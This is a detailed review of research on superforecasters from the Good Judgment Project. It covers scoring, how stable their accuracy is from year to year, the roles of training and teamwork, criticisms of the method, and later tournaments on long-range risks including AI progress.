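# Are superforecasters real? The research evidence on skill, stability and aggregation

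## The tournament that produced superforecasters, and four views of them

Superforecasters are volunteers whom the Good Judgment Project (GJP) put into elite teams after they scored unusually well at assigning probabilities to political and economic events. GJP, a research group led by the psychologists Philip Tetlock and Barbara Mellers, won a forecasting tournament that the US intelligence community sponsored from 2011 to 2015. The book *Superforecasting* (2015), by Tetlock and the journalist Dan Gardner, made the word famous. People have argued ever since about whether superforecasters have a lasting skill, are at the high end of an ordinary range of ability, owe their scores to hard work, or have a knack for answering questions of little use.

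In a study Tetlock published in 2005, before the tournament, 284 experts made about 29,000 predictions and often did no better than random guessing. But Tetlock, Mellers and colleagues (2014) point out in *Forecasting Tournaments* that these experts had little reason to excel, because they took part anonymously and no one won or lost in public.

The Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), the research arm of US intelligence, set up a forecasting tournament among five university teams. Each team recruited forecasters, collected their probabilities and combined them by whatever method it liked. All five answered the same questions, and IARPA scored them the same way. Over four years, more than 25,000 forecasters made well over a million predictions, according to *Superforecasting* (Schoemaker and Tetlock, 2016).

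*Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament* (Mellers, Ungar and colleagues, 2014) reports on the 199 questions from the tournament's first two years. One was whether Silvio Berlusconi would leave office as Italy's prime minister before 1 January 2012. Another was whether government forces would have a deadly clash in the South or East China Sea by the end of 2011. Questions stayed open for between 2 and 418 days, with an average of 102, and forecasters could revise their estimates as often as they wished until a question closed. The question writers aimed for events that they thought had between a 10% and 90% chance of happening. All of GJP's findings about accuracy concern questions of this kind, with a near deadline and a clear answer.

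### Scoring a forecast

GJP used the Brier score, which runs from 0 (perfect) to 2 (worst). It is the sum of the squared gaps between the forecast and what happened, with one gap for each possible outcome. Mellers and colleagues give the example of someone who puts 90% on an event, and so 10% on its not happening. If the event happens, the score is (0.9 − 1)² + (0.1 − 0)² = 0.02. If it does not, the score is (0.9 − 0)² + (0.1 − 1)² = 1.62. A forecaster who says 50% gets 0.5 either way, so saying 90% instead improves the score by 0.48 if the event happens and worsens it by 1.12 if it does not. A forecaster gets the best expected score by stating the probability she really believes.

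GJP averaged each person's scores over the days a question stayed open and over all the questions the person answered. Since people chose their own questions, a raw average would favor anyone who stuck to easy ones, so the researchers standardized the scores by rating each forecast against other people's forecasts on the same question. A score of 0.4 is good on a question that nearly everybody got wrong but poor on one that nearly everybody got right.

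Accuracy depends on calibration and resolution. Calibration is how closely stated probabilities match the frequency of events. When a well-calibrated forecaster says 80%, the event happens about 80% of the time. Resolution is how well the forecasts separate events that happen from events that don't. Suppose that 50 of 100 events happen. Ann says 50% every time. She is perfectly calibrated, but her forecasts are useless because they are the same for every event, and she scores 0.5. Ben says 80% for half of the events, of which 40 happen, and 20% for the other half, of which 10 happen. He is also perfectly calibrated, but he scores better, at 0.32, because he has separated likely events from unlikely ones. An equally well-calibrated forecaster who said 93% and 7% instead would score about 0.13, close to the best individual score in the tournament's second year. *Evidence on good forecasting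 practices from the Good Judgment Project* (Kokotajlo, 2019) puts that best score at 0.14 and the score for random guessing on the tournament's questions at 0.53.

No single question can show who is skilled. On the China Sea question, GJP's best forecasters started at roughly 20%, the historical rate for a period of that length, and sensibly lowered their forecasts as the weeks passed quietly. Then, on 11 December 2011, a Chinese fisherman stabbed a South Korean coast guard officer to death with broken glass. GJP's trained teams averaged 1.44 on that question, about what a steady forecast of 15% would earn, and did worse than untrained people working alone. Such luck evens out over many questions, but never entirely, so anyone who picks out top scorers has to worry about regression to the mean. People at the top of a ranking are usually both good and lucky. Their luck does not carry over,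 so they tend to score closer to the average next time. If the ranking reflected only luck, they would fall all the way back to the average.

### Choosing the first sixty

The first year of GJP's own experiment began with 2,246 volunteers. Most were American men. All had at least a bachelor's degree, and nearly two thirds had some postgraduate training. GJP paid them $150 for taking part, regardless of how well they forecast. It randomly assigned them to 12 conditions, which combined three kinds of training (none, scenario training and probability training) with four ways of working: alone, alone but able to see other people's forecasts, in a team, or in a prediction market. In the market, people traded contracts on events, and the price served as the forecast.

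After the first year, the researchers put the five best performers from each condition, 60 people in all, into five teams of 12 for the second year. GJP's papers call this treatment "tracking", after the school practice of grouping pupils by ability.

So the first superforecasters were the best within each condition, not necessarily the best 60 overall. Someone who came sixth among the trained team members missed out, even though they may well have forecast better than someone who came fifth among the untrained people working alone. An advantage of this method is that training and teamwork could not get someone selected by themselves, because the people who had neither got just as many places.

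The researchers also chose the size of the elite. GJP describes 60 out of 2,246 people, or 2.7%, as the top 2%. *Modeling Probability Forecasts via Information Diversity* (2014), which draws on GJP's data, gives the yearly cut as the top 1%. *The Reasoning Under Uncertainty Trap* (2024) cites a later count in which about 1.5% of 14,300 participants reached the rank over more than a decade. All of these are shares of people who volunteered to forecast foreign politics, so none of them is an estimate for the general public.

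The meaning of the word has also changed. GJP's early papers applied it to individuals with good scores. Good Judgment, the company that carries on the project's work, objects to its use for anybody who forecasts well. Its *The Hype and the Evidence about AI Forecasting* describes superforecasting as "a specific, research-backed, team-based process". A process can work even if no member is remarkable, and evidence for the process is easy to mistake for evidence about the people.

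### Found and then made better

Mellers and Tetlock think the elite teams showed lasting skill. Experts disagreed when GJP asked them about its plan to form these teams. Some expected no benefit because the chosen forecasters had been lucky and would soon do worse, or feared that the title would make them conceited. Others thought past performance and intelligence were the best predictors of future performance, and that superforecasters were strong on both. GJP reported that the optimists were right, since the elite forecasters maintained their performance the following year.

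Mellers, Stone and colleagues (2015) describe superforecasters as "partly discovered and partly created" in *Identifying and Cultivating Superforecasters as a Method of Improving Probabilistic Predictions*. They credit four things that strengthen one another: mental abilities and habits of thought, skills particular to the task, commitment, and stimulating surroundings. This claim is more modest than the label suggests, because it does not require superforecasters to be fundamentally different from other people. Tetlock and colleagues still wanted to know how the elite would have done without the title, and how ordinary forecasters would have done if told that they were late bloomers. They could not learn this from the tournament, because the 60 people chosen received the title and the gifted teammates at the same time.

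### The top of a curve

Scott Alexander (2016), in *Book Review*, a post on his blog Slate Star Codex, accepts that superforecasters are skilled but objects to treating them as a distinct category. He could find no sign of a natural break between them and everyone else. "Two percent of forecasters were in the top two percent," he writes, and then Tetlock gave them a name. He warns against saying that "2% of people are superforecasters", which makes it sound as if GJP had discovered a separate kind of person. He still calls their staying power "definitely a real thing".

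He is right about the category, because GJP's researchers ranked people and drew a line. But a line across a continuum can still pick out people who are very good. A participant in the LessWrong discussion *Are superforecasters a real phenomenon* compares superforecasters to NBA players, who are enormously better than the average person even though skill declines without a gap through the lesser professional leagues, the college divisions and the high school bench.

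The same discussion began with a Vox article, which had reported that Tetlock and his collaborators "discovered that prediction follows a power law distribution". In a power law, the share of cases above a given size shrinks slowly as the size grows, with no upper limit, so a few cases are far larger than the rest, as with city populations or personal fortunes. One commenter followed the article's link to an earlier Vox piece and found nothing there about power laws. Brier scores also run only from 0 to 2, so their distribution can't have the long tail that defines a power law. Even if the claim were true, it would not make superforecasters a separate class, because a power law is a smooth curve without a break in it. Readers can plot the actual distribution from GJP's forecasts, whose public release IARPA (2017) announced.

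### People who try harder

David Manheim, an early superforecaster, gave the most interesting of the four answers in the LessWrong discussion, because he accepts the results but then explains much of them away. He says a clear group did outperform for several years, and that rankings within the group were more stable than chance would produce. But he thinks the biggest difference between the top forecasters and the rest was how often they updated their forecasts. Many of the weaker performers had stopped visiting the site, so their old forecasts became outdated.

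The scoring makes this matter a great deal. Suppose two people both put 30% on an event when a 100-day question opens, and the event never happens. The first never updates the forecast and scores 0.18 every day. The second comes back at the halfway point, sees that nothing has changed, and cuts the forecast to 10%, which scores 0.02 a day from then on. The second person's average is 0.10, little more than half the first's error, even though they made the same initial judgment. Manheim adds that he and others sometimes revised a forecast a couple of days before the question closed, when the event had already been decided, and gained noticeably from it.

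He compares superforecasting to online games in which players can pay for better equipment. Getting near the top takes skill, but the winners are also the people willing to spend the most money or, in forecasting, the most time. He doubts that superforecasters are real "except in the sense that most people don't try". He would still rely on their forecasts as long as they keep up the habits that made them accurate.

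Correcting a forecast after the news has settled the question takes only time and diligence, but lowering one by the right amount because six weeks have passed without relevant news also takes skilled judgment. Manheim does not say how much of the advantage came from each.

### Good at the wrong thing?

Nassim Taleb, a former derivatives trader who wrote *The Black Swan*, has a different objection. In *On Single Point Forecasts for Fat-Tailed Variables*, Taleb, Bar-Yam and Cirillo (2020) call superforecasting a "masquerade". They say that the chance of a yes-or-no event, crossing a threshold, is one of the few quantities that can be forecast when extremes dominate, and that the Brier score suits it well, but they argue that it is the wrong quantity for managing risk.

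Let P be the chance that a war kills more than K people. A planner needs to know the expected harm from such wars, which *The Probability Conflation* (Taleb, Richman and colleagues, 2023) splits into two parts. The first is K times P, the harm at the threshold. The second is the sum of the chances of exceeding each number above K, which depends on how fast those chances fall. If they fall as a power of the death toll, with exponent α, the total is K × P × α/(α − 1). That is 1.5 times K × P when α = 3 and 11 times K × P when α = 1.1. If P is the same in both cases, a forecaster can get it exactly right in each, even though the expected harm is about seven times larger in the second. At α = 1 or below, where Taleb and his co-authors place pandemics and wars, the sum has no finite value. The size of the human population caps the real figure, but an average over past cases is still a very poor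 guide to it.

In *False Dichotomy Alert*, Tetlock, Lu and Mellers (2022) answer that GJP set out to help intelligence analysts with short-range questions, not to measure extreme risks. They describe the two programs as complementary and illustrate this with rough curves modeled on the tournament. Superforecasters who catch half of the real threats raise a false alarm in 16% of the other cases, while regular forecasters who catch half raise one in 31%. Better forecasters raise fewer false alarms whatever share of threats they catch, but it is up to policymakers to decide how many to accept, and someone who fears catastrophe may accept a great many.

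Tetlock and colleagues' best argument is that no government can prepare at full strength for every imaginable disaster, so it has to rank them, and ranking requires judgments of probability whether or not anyone writes them down. They ask what a prudent president would have done in the fall of 2019 if the estimated chance of a pandemic in 2020 had risen from 1% to 10%. This argument seems right, and it defeats the charge that such forecasts are worthless. It does not answer Taleb's point about magnitude. On that point, they concede that nobody had tested superforecasters on extreme risks and that there are sound statistical reasons to expect superforecasters' edge to fade as events become rarer.

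Taleb and colleagues questioned whether refining the chance of a conflict in the South China Sea from 15% to 17% would change any decision. They also asked why, if superforecasters are so good, "why aren't they so rich?" This objection is weaker than it sounds, since GJP had not claimed that they could predict markets. Tetlock and his co-authors give tomorrow's move in the S&P 500 as an example of a question too hard for almost anyone to get better at. The related suggestion to test superforecasters on sports and elections, where data are plentiful and bets pay out, is fair.

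In *Superforecasting will not save us*, published in Engelsberg Ideas in the autumn of 2022, Suzanne Raine argued on non-statistical grounds that forecasting of this kind treats the future as something to watch and hides assumptions about what we ourselves will do. In her example, from that year's European energy scare, warnings of blackouts led governments to fill their gas stores to nearly 95%, and the gloomy forecasts then looked wrong partly because governments had acted on them. She would have analysts ask what might alter Vladimir Putin's decision about using nuclear weapons, and what each possible response would lead to, instead of whether he will use them.

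That is good advice for analysts, but following it requires forecasts. Raine says planning should start, at the latest, once analysis suggests an event is more likely than not, and someone has to judge when that is. Her preferred form, "if we do this, x might happen", is a conditional forecast. The tournament included some questions of that type, and IARPA's program description, *Aggregative Contingent Estimation (ACE)*, lists conditional probabilities among the program's aims. Conditional forecasts are harder to score, because they can be checked only for the course a government actually takes.

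Taleb and Raine leave open whether some people are reliably better than others at the questions IARPA asked. The other three views all say yes but differ on what the advantage consists of. If it was mostly luck, it should have shrunk once the chosen 60 faced new questions. A lasting advantage could still come from ability, hours of work, training or the company of other strong forecasters, and Manheim and GJP weigh these differently. Comparisons between groups, above all the well-known claim that superforecasters beat intelligence analysts who had classified information, mostly set one combined forecast against another. Inferring any single forecaster's skill from them takes some care.

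## Does their accuracy last?

Mellers and colleagues used the tournament's second year to test whether the first superforecasters had been skilled or lucky. Their accuracy would probably regress somewhat toward the mean either way, so the size of the drop matters more than whether there was one.

GJP reported no drop in the superforecasters' accuracy. Mellers and colleagues found "no evidence of Year 2 regression to the mean". On forecasts from the first week of a question, when uncertainty is greatest, the superforecasters averaged 0.25 in Year 2, while people with probability training on ordinary teams averaged 0.40. According to *Identifying and Cultivating Superforecasters as a Method of Improving Probabilistic Predictions*, the superforecasters defied the expected regression two years in a row. But the main text of the 2014 article doesn't give a Year 1 score for the sixty people chosen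 as superforecasters, so readers can't check this by comparing the two years.

Kokotajlo is more cautious. He reports "some regression to the mean" but says that roughly 70% of superforecasters kept their status from one year to the next. He also gives a correlation of 0.65 between all forecasters' accuracy in one year and in the next. (A correlation of 0 would mean the first year's scores were no guide to the second's, and a correlation of 1 that they predicted them perfectly.) He takes both figures from Tetlock and Gardner's book. The two are hard to reconcile, although people often cite them together as proof of skill.

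### How far the top 2% should fall

Suppose that forecasters' scores in two consecutive years are jointly normal with a correlation of 0.65. To get into the top 2% in the first year, a forecaster has to score at least 2.05 standard deviations better than average. The average member of that group scores 2.42 standard deviations better. The next year, the group's expected lead over the average forecaster is 0.65 × 2.42, or about 1.57 standard deviations.

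So the group should lose about a third of its lead. Its average member would then be 1.57 standard deviations above the mean, still ahead of about 94% of the field. But the cutoff for the top 2% is still 2.05 standard deviations, and only about 27% of the group would reach it again, compared with 2% if results were pure luck. A 70% repeat rate would require a correlation of about 0.95.

The simplest explanation is that "kept their status" meant something looser than staying in the top 2%, which is how Kokotajlo reads it. At a correlation of 0.65, about 70% of the top 2% would land in the top eighth the following year. So the 70% figure is unsurprising if GJP let people keep the title as long as they stayed reasonably near the top.

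The number of questions makes only a small difference. Superforecasters answered 95 questions on average in Year 2, and members of regular teams answered 61, so luck affected the superforecasters' scores less. But judging by how consistent GJP's scores were from question to question, going from 61 questions to 95 would raise the correlation between years only from 0.65 to about 0.68. The share who repeat would still be just under 30%.

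The scores may also not follow a bell curve. If a few people were far ahead of everyone else, they could slip a little and still be in the top 2%. GJP's ordinary forecasters show little sign of this, since the best was only about 2 standard deviations better than average, while the worst was about 4.6 worse. Those figures leave out the superforecasters, though, so they can't show how scores were distributed at the very top.

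The elite teams could explain both the 70% repeat rate and the lack of regression to the mean in GJP's results. To lift the repeat rate from 27% to 70%, the teams would have had to improve their members' scores by about 0.9 standard deviations. An improvement of that size would also cancel the expected drop of 0.85 in the group's average.

The main weakness of the founding evidence is that top scorers were given the superforecaster title and gifted teammates just as the test began, so the effects of this treatment can't be separated from lasting skill. A better design would have picked 120 top scorers and randomly assigned half of them to elite teams. The other half would have shown how much top scorers' accuracy falls without special treatment.

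### Consistency without the elite teams

Some of GJP's data avoid this problem. In *The Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (2015), Mellers, Stone and colleagues left out the superforecasters and studied 743 other people who took part in both years and made at least 30 predictions. They measured consistency with Cronbach's alpha, which was 0.88. Alpha estimates how closely people's scores on one set of questions would match their scores on another set of the same size, and it would have been close to zero if accuracy had been mostly luck.

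The researchers also picked out the 100 best and the 100 worst forecasters after the first 25 questions had closed, of which people had tried 15 on average. They then followed both groups through the remaining questions, over almost two years. The gap between the groups persisted throughout and averaged 0.54, which the researchers describe as more than half a standard deviation.

That understates the result, because it uses the standard deviation of scores on a single question. People's averages over many questions are much closer together, with a standard deviation of 0.29. On that scale, the two groups were nearly two standard deviations apart. If the early and late scores had matched perfectly, the gap would have been about 3.2 standard deviations, so the actual gap was well below that but still more than half of it. This is about what one would expect if early and late scores had a correlation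 of just under 0.6, close to the book's 0.65.

Many of these people worked under the same conditions in both years. Those who had probability training and a team in Year 1 usually had them in Year 2 as well, which partly explains why they looked consistent. Training can't have mattered much, since its correlation with accuracy was only 0.17, or about 3% of the variation between people. Teamwork had a larger effect, so the figures probably overstate how much of the consistency comes from the individuals, but not by enough to support the luck theory.

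### Why the published correlations disagree

Other published correlations are as low as 0.18. All the figures below except the 0.65 come from *Talent Spotting in Crowd Prediction* (Atanasov and Himmelstein, 2023), a review of research on identifying good forecasters. (Atanasov had worked on GJP.) The last two rows are from the Hybrid Forecasting Competition, a later IARPA tournament with different participants.

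| Forecasters | Scores compared | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| 515 GJP forecasters | Standardized Brier scores on two random halves of the questions | 0.75 |
| GJP forecasters generally | Accuracy in one year and the next | 0.65 |
| GJP prediction polls | Brier score ranks, seasons 2 and 3 | 0.37 |
| GJP prediction polls | Brier score ranks, seasons 3 and 4 | 0.44 |
| GJP prediction markets | Earnings ranks, seasons 2 and 3 | 0.25 |
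| GJP prediction markets | Earnings ranks, seasons 3 and 4 | 0.18 |
| 326 people recruited openly on the web | Adjusted Brier scores on two sets of questions | 0.36 |
| 547 people recruited on Amazon's Mechanical Turk | Adjusted Brier scores on two sets of questions | 0.54 |

A test with more questions should give more reliable results, because luck averages out. If a test has reliability r, a test k times as long has reliability kr/(1 + (k − 1)r). The 0.75 in the first row rests on about 21 questions in each half. By this formula, twice as many questions would have given 0.86, and half as many would have given 0.60. GJP's seasons generally had over 100 questions, yet ranks from one season to the next correlated at only about 0.4, so the number of questions doesn't explain the lower figure.

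Time is a better explanation. Random halves of the questions come from the same months, so a forecaster who followed the news closely that year did so for both halves. Between seasons, people change jobs, have children or lose interest. The 0.75 measures how consistent people are while their circumstances stay the same, whereas the season figures also reflect changes over the year. The lower season figures are more relevant to anyone who wants to pick forecasters now and use them next year.

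The scoring also matters, because the season figures use leaderboard ranks. In at least the first two years, GJP's running scores gave anyone who skipped a question the average score of others in the same condition. This pulls forecasters' scores toward the middle, especially for those who skip a lot, and makes the forecasters harder to tell apart. The researchers who got 0.88 left out these substituted averages for this reason.

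Market earnings are noisier still. A trader who is right makes money only if the price was wrong, and a few large bets can determine a trader's earnings for a whole season. Three of the 12 original conditions were prediction markets, so GJP must have chosen 15 of the first 60 superforecasters from among market traders, whom it ranked by earnings. If earnings in that first season were as unreliable as in later ones, those 15 people should have kept only about a fifth of their lead. The group as a whole reportedly lost none of its lead, so either the other 45 made up for them or working in elite teams helped a great deal.

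The same amount of luck distorts a ranking more when people are close together in skill, so correlations from different populations are not directly comparable. The later tournament also included web volunteers with as few as five forecasts, whose average scores can be mostly luck, while the GJP study that found a correlation of 0.88 required at least 30.

In the prediction polls, all of these figures are well above zero. Even if the true year-to-year correlation were 0.37, the top 2% of forecasters would be about 0.9 standard deviations above average the next year, better than roughly 81% of the field. They would still be a useful group, but a correlation of 0.65 would put them ahead of 94%. The evidence that skill lasts is much stronger than the evidence on how much of it the very best forecasters keep.

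### Finding superforecasters somewhere else

An outside team, Katsagounos, Thomakos and colleagues (2020), tried to repeat GJP's result on a small scale in *Superforecasting reality check*. They recruited 314 people from universities, the public sector and business in one European country to answer 14 geopolitical questions over nine months. Participants worked alone and anonymously. Those who answered enough questions got a free project management course worth €650, and 195 people stayed to the end.

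The researchers used the first six questions to find promising forecasters and the last eight to check them. Nobody joined an elite team in between, which makes this a cleaner test of persistence than GJP's. Three people were in the top 2% on at least five of the first six questions, and two of them were also in the top 2% on at least six of the last eight. When the cutoff was the top quarter, which is 49 people in this sample, 38 people met both standards.

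Only two of three cases persisted, so the true rate of persistence could be anywhere from about 10% to nearly 100%. The 38 are more impressive, because if chance had decided each question independently, the expected number to pass both stages would have been far below one.

But the rule may reward boldness as well as good judgment. If most of the 14 events did not happen, someone who habitually says 1% will beat someone who habitually says 5% on most questions, although by less than 0.005 in Brier score each time. The rule also takes no account of how badly people do on the questions where they fall short of the threshold. A forecaster could say 1% every time, be disastrously wrong on three events, and still pass both stages. An answer of 1% would have done very well on the paper's example question, whether the United States would ask to leave the UN climate convention by 30 May 2017. Picking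 people by their average score in each stage would have been safer, because the Brier score penalizes a single bad miss so heavily.

A short test may also be a faster way to find good forecasters. *The forecasting proficiency test*, in the newsletter Telling the Future, describes a test from the Forecasting Research Institute, developed by a team under Mark Himmelstein, that predicts more than 60% of the variation in how well people forecast in other settings. This is a correlation of at least 0.77, which would be impossible if forecasting accuracy were mostly luck.

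### From geopolitics to AI and climate

GJP's questions ranged widely within politics and economics, and people who did well on one kind tended to do well on others. Mellers, Stone and colleagues sorted the questions by region, by format and by how long they stayed open. Each time, a single factor accounted for a large part of the differences between forecasters. The links were weaker in Tetlock's older study of experts. Atanasov and Himmelstein report that the experts' scores inside and outside their specialties correlated at 0.39 for calibration and 0.31 for resolution. The correlations between short-term and long-term forecasts were 0.53 for calibration and 0.44 for resolution.

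The 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament was a harder test. In it, 169 superforecasters and subject experts answered questions about threats to humanity, including AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. When the Forecasting Research Institute published *What did forecasters get right and wrong* in 2025, 38 of the 172 questions had known answers.

Superforecasters did about as well as experts answering questions in their own fields. The most and least accurate groups of participants were only 0.18 standard deviations apart, a difference that could easily be chance. Members of the educated public did far worse, scoring 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant. So superforecasters' skill seems to carry over to technical subjects well enough to match specialists, but not to beat them.

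Neither group's individual forecasters did better than two simple rules, predicting no change and predicting that current trends would continue. The institute points out that such rules suit many of the questions, which concerned unlikely events that did not happen or quantities that change slowly. Taking the median of participants' forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation. There is weak evidence that the median beat the no-change rule, but it did not beat the trend rule.

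The superforecasters' worst results were on AI. The table shows the probability each group gave to what happened on three tests of language models and at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for high school students.

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
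| Score reached on QuALITY (reading long passages) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the Olympiad in July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

If these had been four yes-or-no questions, the superforecasters' average Brier score would have been about 1.64 and the experts' about 1.17. Both groups did badly, since answering 50% each time would have scored 0.5, and the superforecasters did worse than the experts.

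These should not be counted as four separate failures, because anyone who underestimated the general pace of AI would have missed all four. On climate technology, the superforecasters came closer than the experts. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024, while the superforecasters' median forecast had been $4.50 and the experts' $3.50. Machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air removed 0.01 million tons that year, where superforecasters had expected 0.32 million and experts 0.60 million. In all six cases the superforecasters expected less progress than the experts did. This made their forecasts less accurate on AI and more accurate on climate technology, and no one could have predicted from their GJP record which effect it would have.

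People in the tournament also had to forecast two or three years ahead, while GJP's questions stayed open for about a hundred days on average. Because the subject and the time span both differed from GJP's, the results can't show which difference eliminated the superforecasters' usual advantage.

So far, the tournament's results are little help in deciding whom to believe about catastrophe later this century. Participants' accuracy on the 38 questions had almost no correlation with how likely they thought any of the long-term disasters were. More questions will resolve in 2030, including whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will by then have affirmed that artificial general intelligence exists. Superforecasters gave that a 1% chance, and experts gave it 9%.

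## Ability, effort, training or teamwork?

GJP tested two possible causes of superforecasters' accuracy, training and teamwork, by randomly assigning people to those conditions. Later differences between the groups are therefore good evidence of cause and effect. But superforecasters had to earn their places in the elite teams. In *Bias, Information, Noise*, Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues (2021), including Mellers and Tetlock, acknowledge that this leaves elite status with no control group, only comparison groups such as ordinary teams with training.

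### Forty-five minutes of training

The probability training that Mellers and colleagues tested took about 45 minutes at the start of the forecasting year. It taught people to start from a reference class, a set of similar past cases. For example, to forecast whether a prime minister will fall within three months, someone might first work out how often prime ministers fall in a three-month period. The training also taught people to average estimates from models, polls and expert panels, and to guard against overconfidence and looking only for evidence that fits their existing beliefs. An alternative course, scenario training, taught people to imagine more possible futures and lay them out in decision trees.

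Both probability training and scenario training helped in Year 1, but probability training helped more. Among people working alone, those with probability training scored 0.40 on forecasts made in a question's first week, while untrained people scored 0.44. In the last week, the scores were 0.29 and 0.31. Probability training helped again in Year 2, even though the untrained group included some people who had taken the scenario course the year before.

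GJP repeated the experiment in each of the tournament's four years, and training improved accuracy every time. *Small steps to accuracy* (Atanasov, Witkowski and colleagues, 2020) reports an improvement of roughly 8% to 10%. The gain was largest in the second year, at 12%, and smallest in the third, at 6%. In the fourth year, whenever trained people explained a forecast, GJP asked them to tick the lessons they had used. Using reference classes was associated with better accuracy, but using the political science lessons, added the year before, was not. People chose when to apply each lesson, so this is weaker evidence than the experiment.

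Training also made people less overconfident. *Confidence Calibration in a Multiyear Geopolitical Forecasting Competition* (Moore, Swift and colleagues, 2017) examined nearly 500,000 forecasts from three years and found that confidence exceeded accuracy by about 3 percentage points. Training halved overconfidence over the following year, and training and teamwork together cut it to 1 point.

These results are impressive for less than an hour of training, but training explains little of the superforecasters' lead. A third of the first sixty superforecasters came from conditions with no training, and superforecasters also did far better than trained forecasters on ordinary teams.

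### What an ordinary team adds

GJP's ordinary teams had up to 25 members in Year 1 and up to 15 in Year 2. Members didn't have to meet, and used a website to share news articles, explain their forecasts and criticize one another's reasoning. They also received some extra instruction in how to do this well, so the experiment tested teamwork and that instruction together.

In both years, teams beat people who worked alone. In Year 1, people who worked alone but could see the spread of other people's forecasts did better than those who couldn't and worse than teams, which suggests that discussion adds a benefit beyond seeing others' forecasts. Within teams, people who commented more were somewhat more accurate.

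The table shows average Year 2 Brier scores for forecasts made at different points while a question was open. It covers questions that stayed open for at least a month.

| Forecasters | First week | Middle two weeks | Last week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 0.25 | 0.19 | 0.07 |
| Ordinary team, probability training | 0.40 | 0.28 | 0.16 |
| Ordinary team, no training | 0.38 | 0.32 | 0.16 |
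| Alone, probability training | 0.42 | 0.36 | 0.24 |
| Alone, no training | 0.46 | 0.39 | 0.26 |

Teamwork helped more as questions went on, perhaps because teammates need time to find and discuss the news. Averaged over both years and all kinds of training, being on a team instead of working alone improved scores by about 0.04 in the first week and 0.08 in the last. Superforecasters' lead over trained teams shrank from 0.15 in the first week to 0.09 in the last.

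### Which people do well

Mellers and colleagues compared the accuracy of 743 forecasters outside the elite teams with their test scores and what they did on the site. Lower Brier scores are better, so a negative correlation means that people with more of the trait or habit were more accurate. The last column gives the squared correlation, which is the share of the variation in accuracy associated with each item on its own.

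| Trait, condition or habit | Correlation with Brier score | Share of variation |
|---|---|---|
| Forecasts made per question | −0.49 | 24% |
| Time spent on a question before forecasting | −0.30 | 9% |
| Being on a team | −0.30 | 9% |
| Raven's matrices (a test of spotting visual patterns) | −0.23 | 5% |
| Political knowledge (two tests) | −0.18 and −0.20 | 3% to 4% |
| Probability training | −0.17 | 3% |
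| Cognitive Reflection Test (resisting obvious wrong answers) | −0.15 | 2% |
| Actively open-minded thinking | −0.10 | 1% |
| Number of questions attempted | 0.07 | under 1% |

Habits look more important than ability here. Intelligence, political knowledge and open-mindedness together accounted for about 10% of the variation in accuracy, while updating and deliberation accounted for 29%. All of these factors plus training and teamwork accounted for 41% of the variation, leaving most of it unexplained.

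The table understates the role of ability, though. The volunteers were unusually clever, averaging about the same on the Cognitive Reflection Test as students at MIT, and a trait that varies little within a group can't explain much of the variation in its results. The ability tests were also short and imprecise, whereas the site recorded every update. Correcting for measurement error would strengthen the correlation for Raven's matrices to about −0.29 and the one for updating only to about −0.53, but updating would still be a much stronger predictor.

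Ability and habits also overlap, since more intelligent and knowledgeable people updated their forecasts more often. Ability seemed to matter less with practice: the correlation between Raven's scores and forecasting error was −0.22 on the first 50 questions and −0.10 on the last 50.

Results from other participants are broadly similar. Atanasov and Himmelstein report in their review that, in the later Hybrid Forecasting Competition, scores on reasoning and numeracy tests correlated with error at −0.15 to −0.30, and political knowledge correlated more weakly, at about −0.1. They also report that people whose written explanations mentioned reference classes tended to be more accurate, with correlations of −0.18 and −0.32 in two sets of data. They warn that all of these are correlations. They are useful for choosing forecasters but are a poor guide to becoming a better one.

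### Small steps

How much people change their forecasts is as closely related to accuracy as how often they change them. Atanasov and colleagues studied 515 GJP forecasters who worked alone and found that those who made larger updates were less accurate. The correlation between a person's average update size and their Brier score, where higher is worse, was 0.49. The average update was 20 percentage points, compared with 11 for superforecasters. People who made frequent, small updates scored about half a standard deviation better than average, and people who made rare, large ones scored about half a standard deviation worse.

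Small updates are partly the result of a first forecast that was confident for good reason, so they don't show that forecasters should simply change their minds less. Someone who starts close to the right answer has less to correct. If a forecaster weighs evidence perfectly and starts at probability p, the squares of all her later changes, including the final jump to 0 or 1 when the answer is known, should on average add up to p(1 − p). That is 0.25 if she starts at 50% and 0.09 if she starts at 10%.

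The data fit this explanation. People who made small updates had much better first forecasts but only slightly better last ones. Frequent updaters started out no better than anyone else, but their last forecasts were much better. Making a good first estimate and keeping it current therefore seem to be separate strengths, and superforecasters had both.

Restraint in updating may still help in itself. Atanasov and Himmelstein cite an analysis showing that most GJP forecasters changed their probabilities more than their starting points justified. Training also led people to make smaller updates, which accounted for some of the training's benefit, though GJP had not designed the course to do this.

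### Bias, information and noise

Satopää and colleagues tried to work out what kinds of error superforecasters avoid. Their model separates bias, information and noise. They explain these with a game in which a researcher flips a fair coin twice and a forecaster gives the probability of two heads. With no other information, the forecaster should say 25%, which gives an expected Brier score of 0.375.

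If she learns how the first toss landed, she will say 0% after tails and 50% after heads. This information improves her expected score to 0.25. If she wrongly thinks the coin lands heads 60% of the time, she will say 36%, and this bias worsens her score to 0.40. If she mistakes an unrelated toss for the first one, she will again say 0% or 50%, but her forecasts will have no connection to the result. This noise worsens her score to 0.50, even though her forecasts vary just as much as when she had real information.

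From a group's forecasts on many real events, the model estimates how much of their variation follows the outcomes and how much does not. The researchers applied it to yes-or-no questions, mainly using forecasts from 30 days before the answer was known. They found that training, teamwork and elite status improved accuracy mainly by reducing noise. According to slides from INSEAD (2023), the business school where Satopää works, training did almost nothing else, while teamwork and elite status also reduced bias and added information. Good Judgment's *Want better forecasting?* likewise describes lower noise as superforecasters' greatest advantage over regular forecasters, who also had more bias and less or poorer information.

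To test their method, the researchers simulated a group resembling GJP's untrained solitary forecasters, facing events that happen 21% of the time. By the model's formula, that group's expected Brier score is about 0.55. Removing all of its bias would lower the score to 0.44, while removing all of its noise would lower it to 0.36. Forecasters like these have more to gain from ignoring irrelevant news and applying the same standards every time than from correcting a general tendency to expect too much change.

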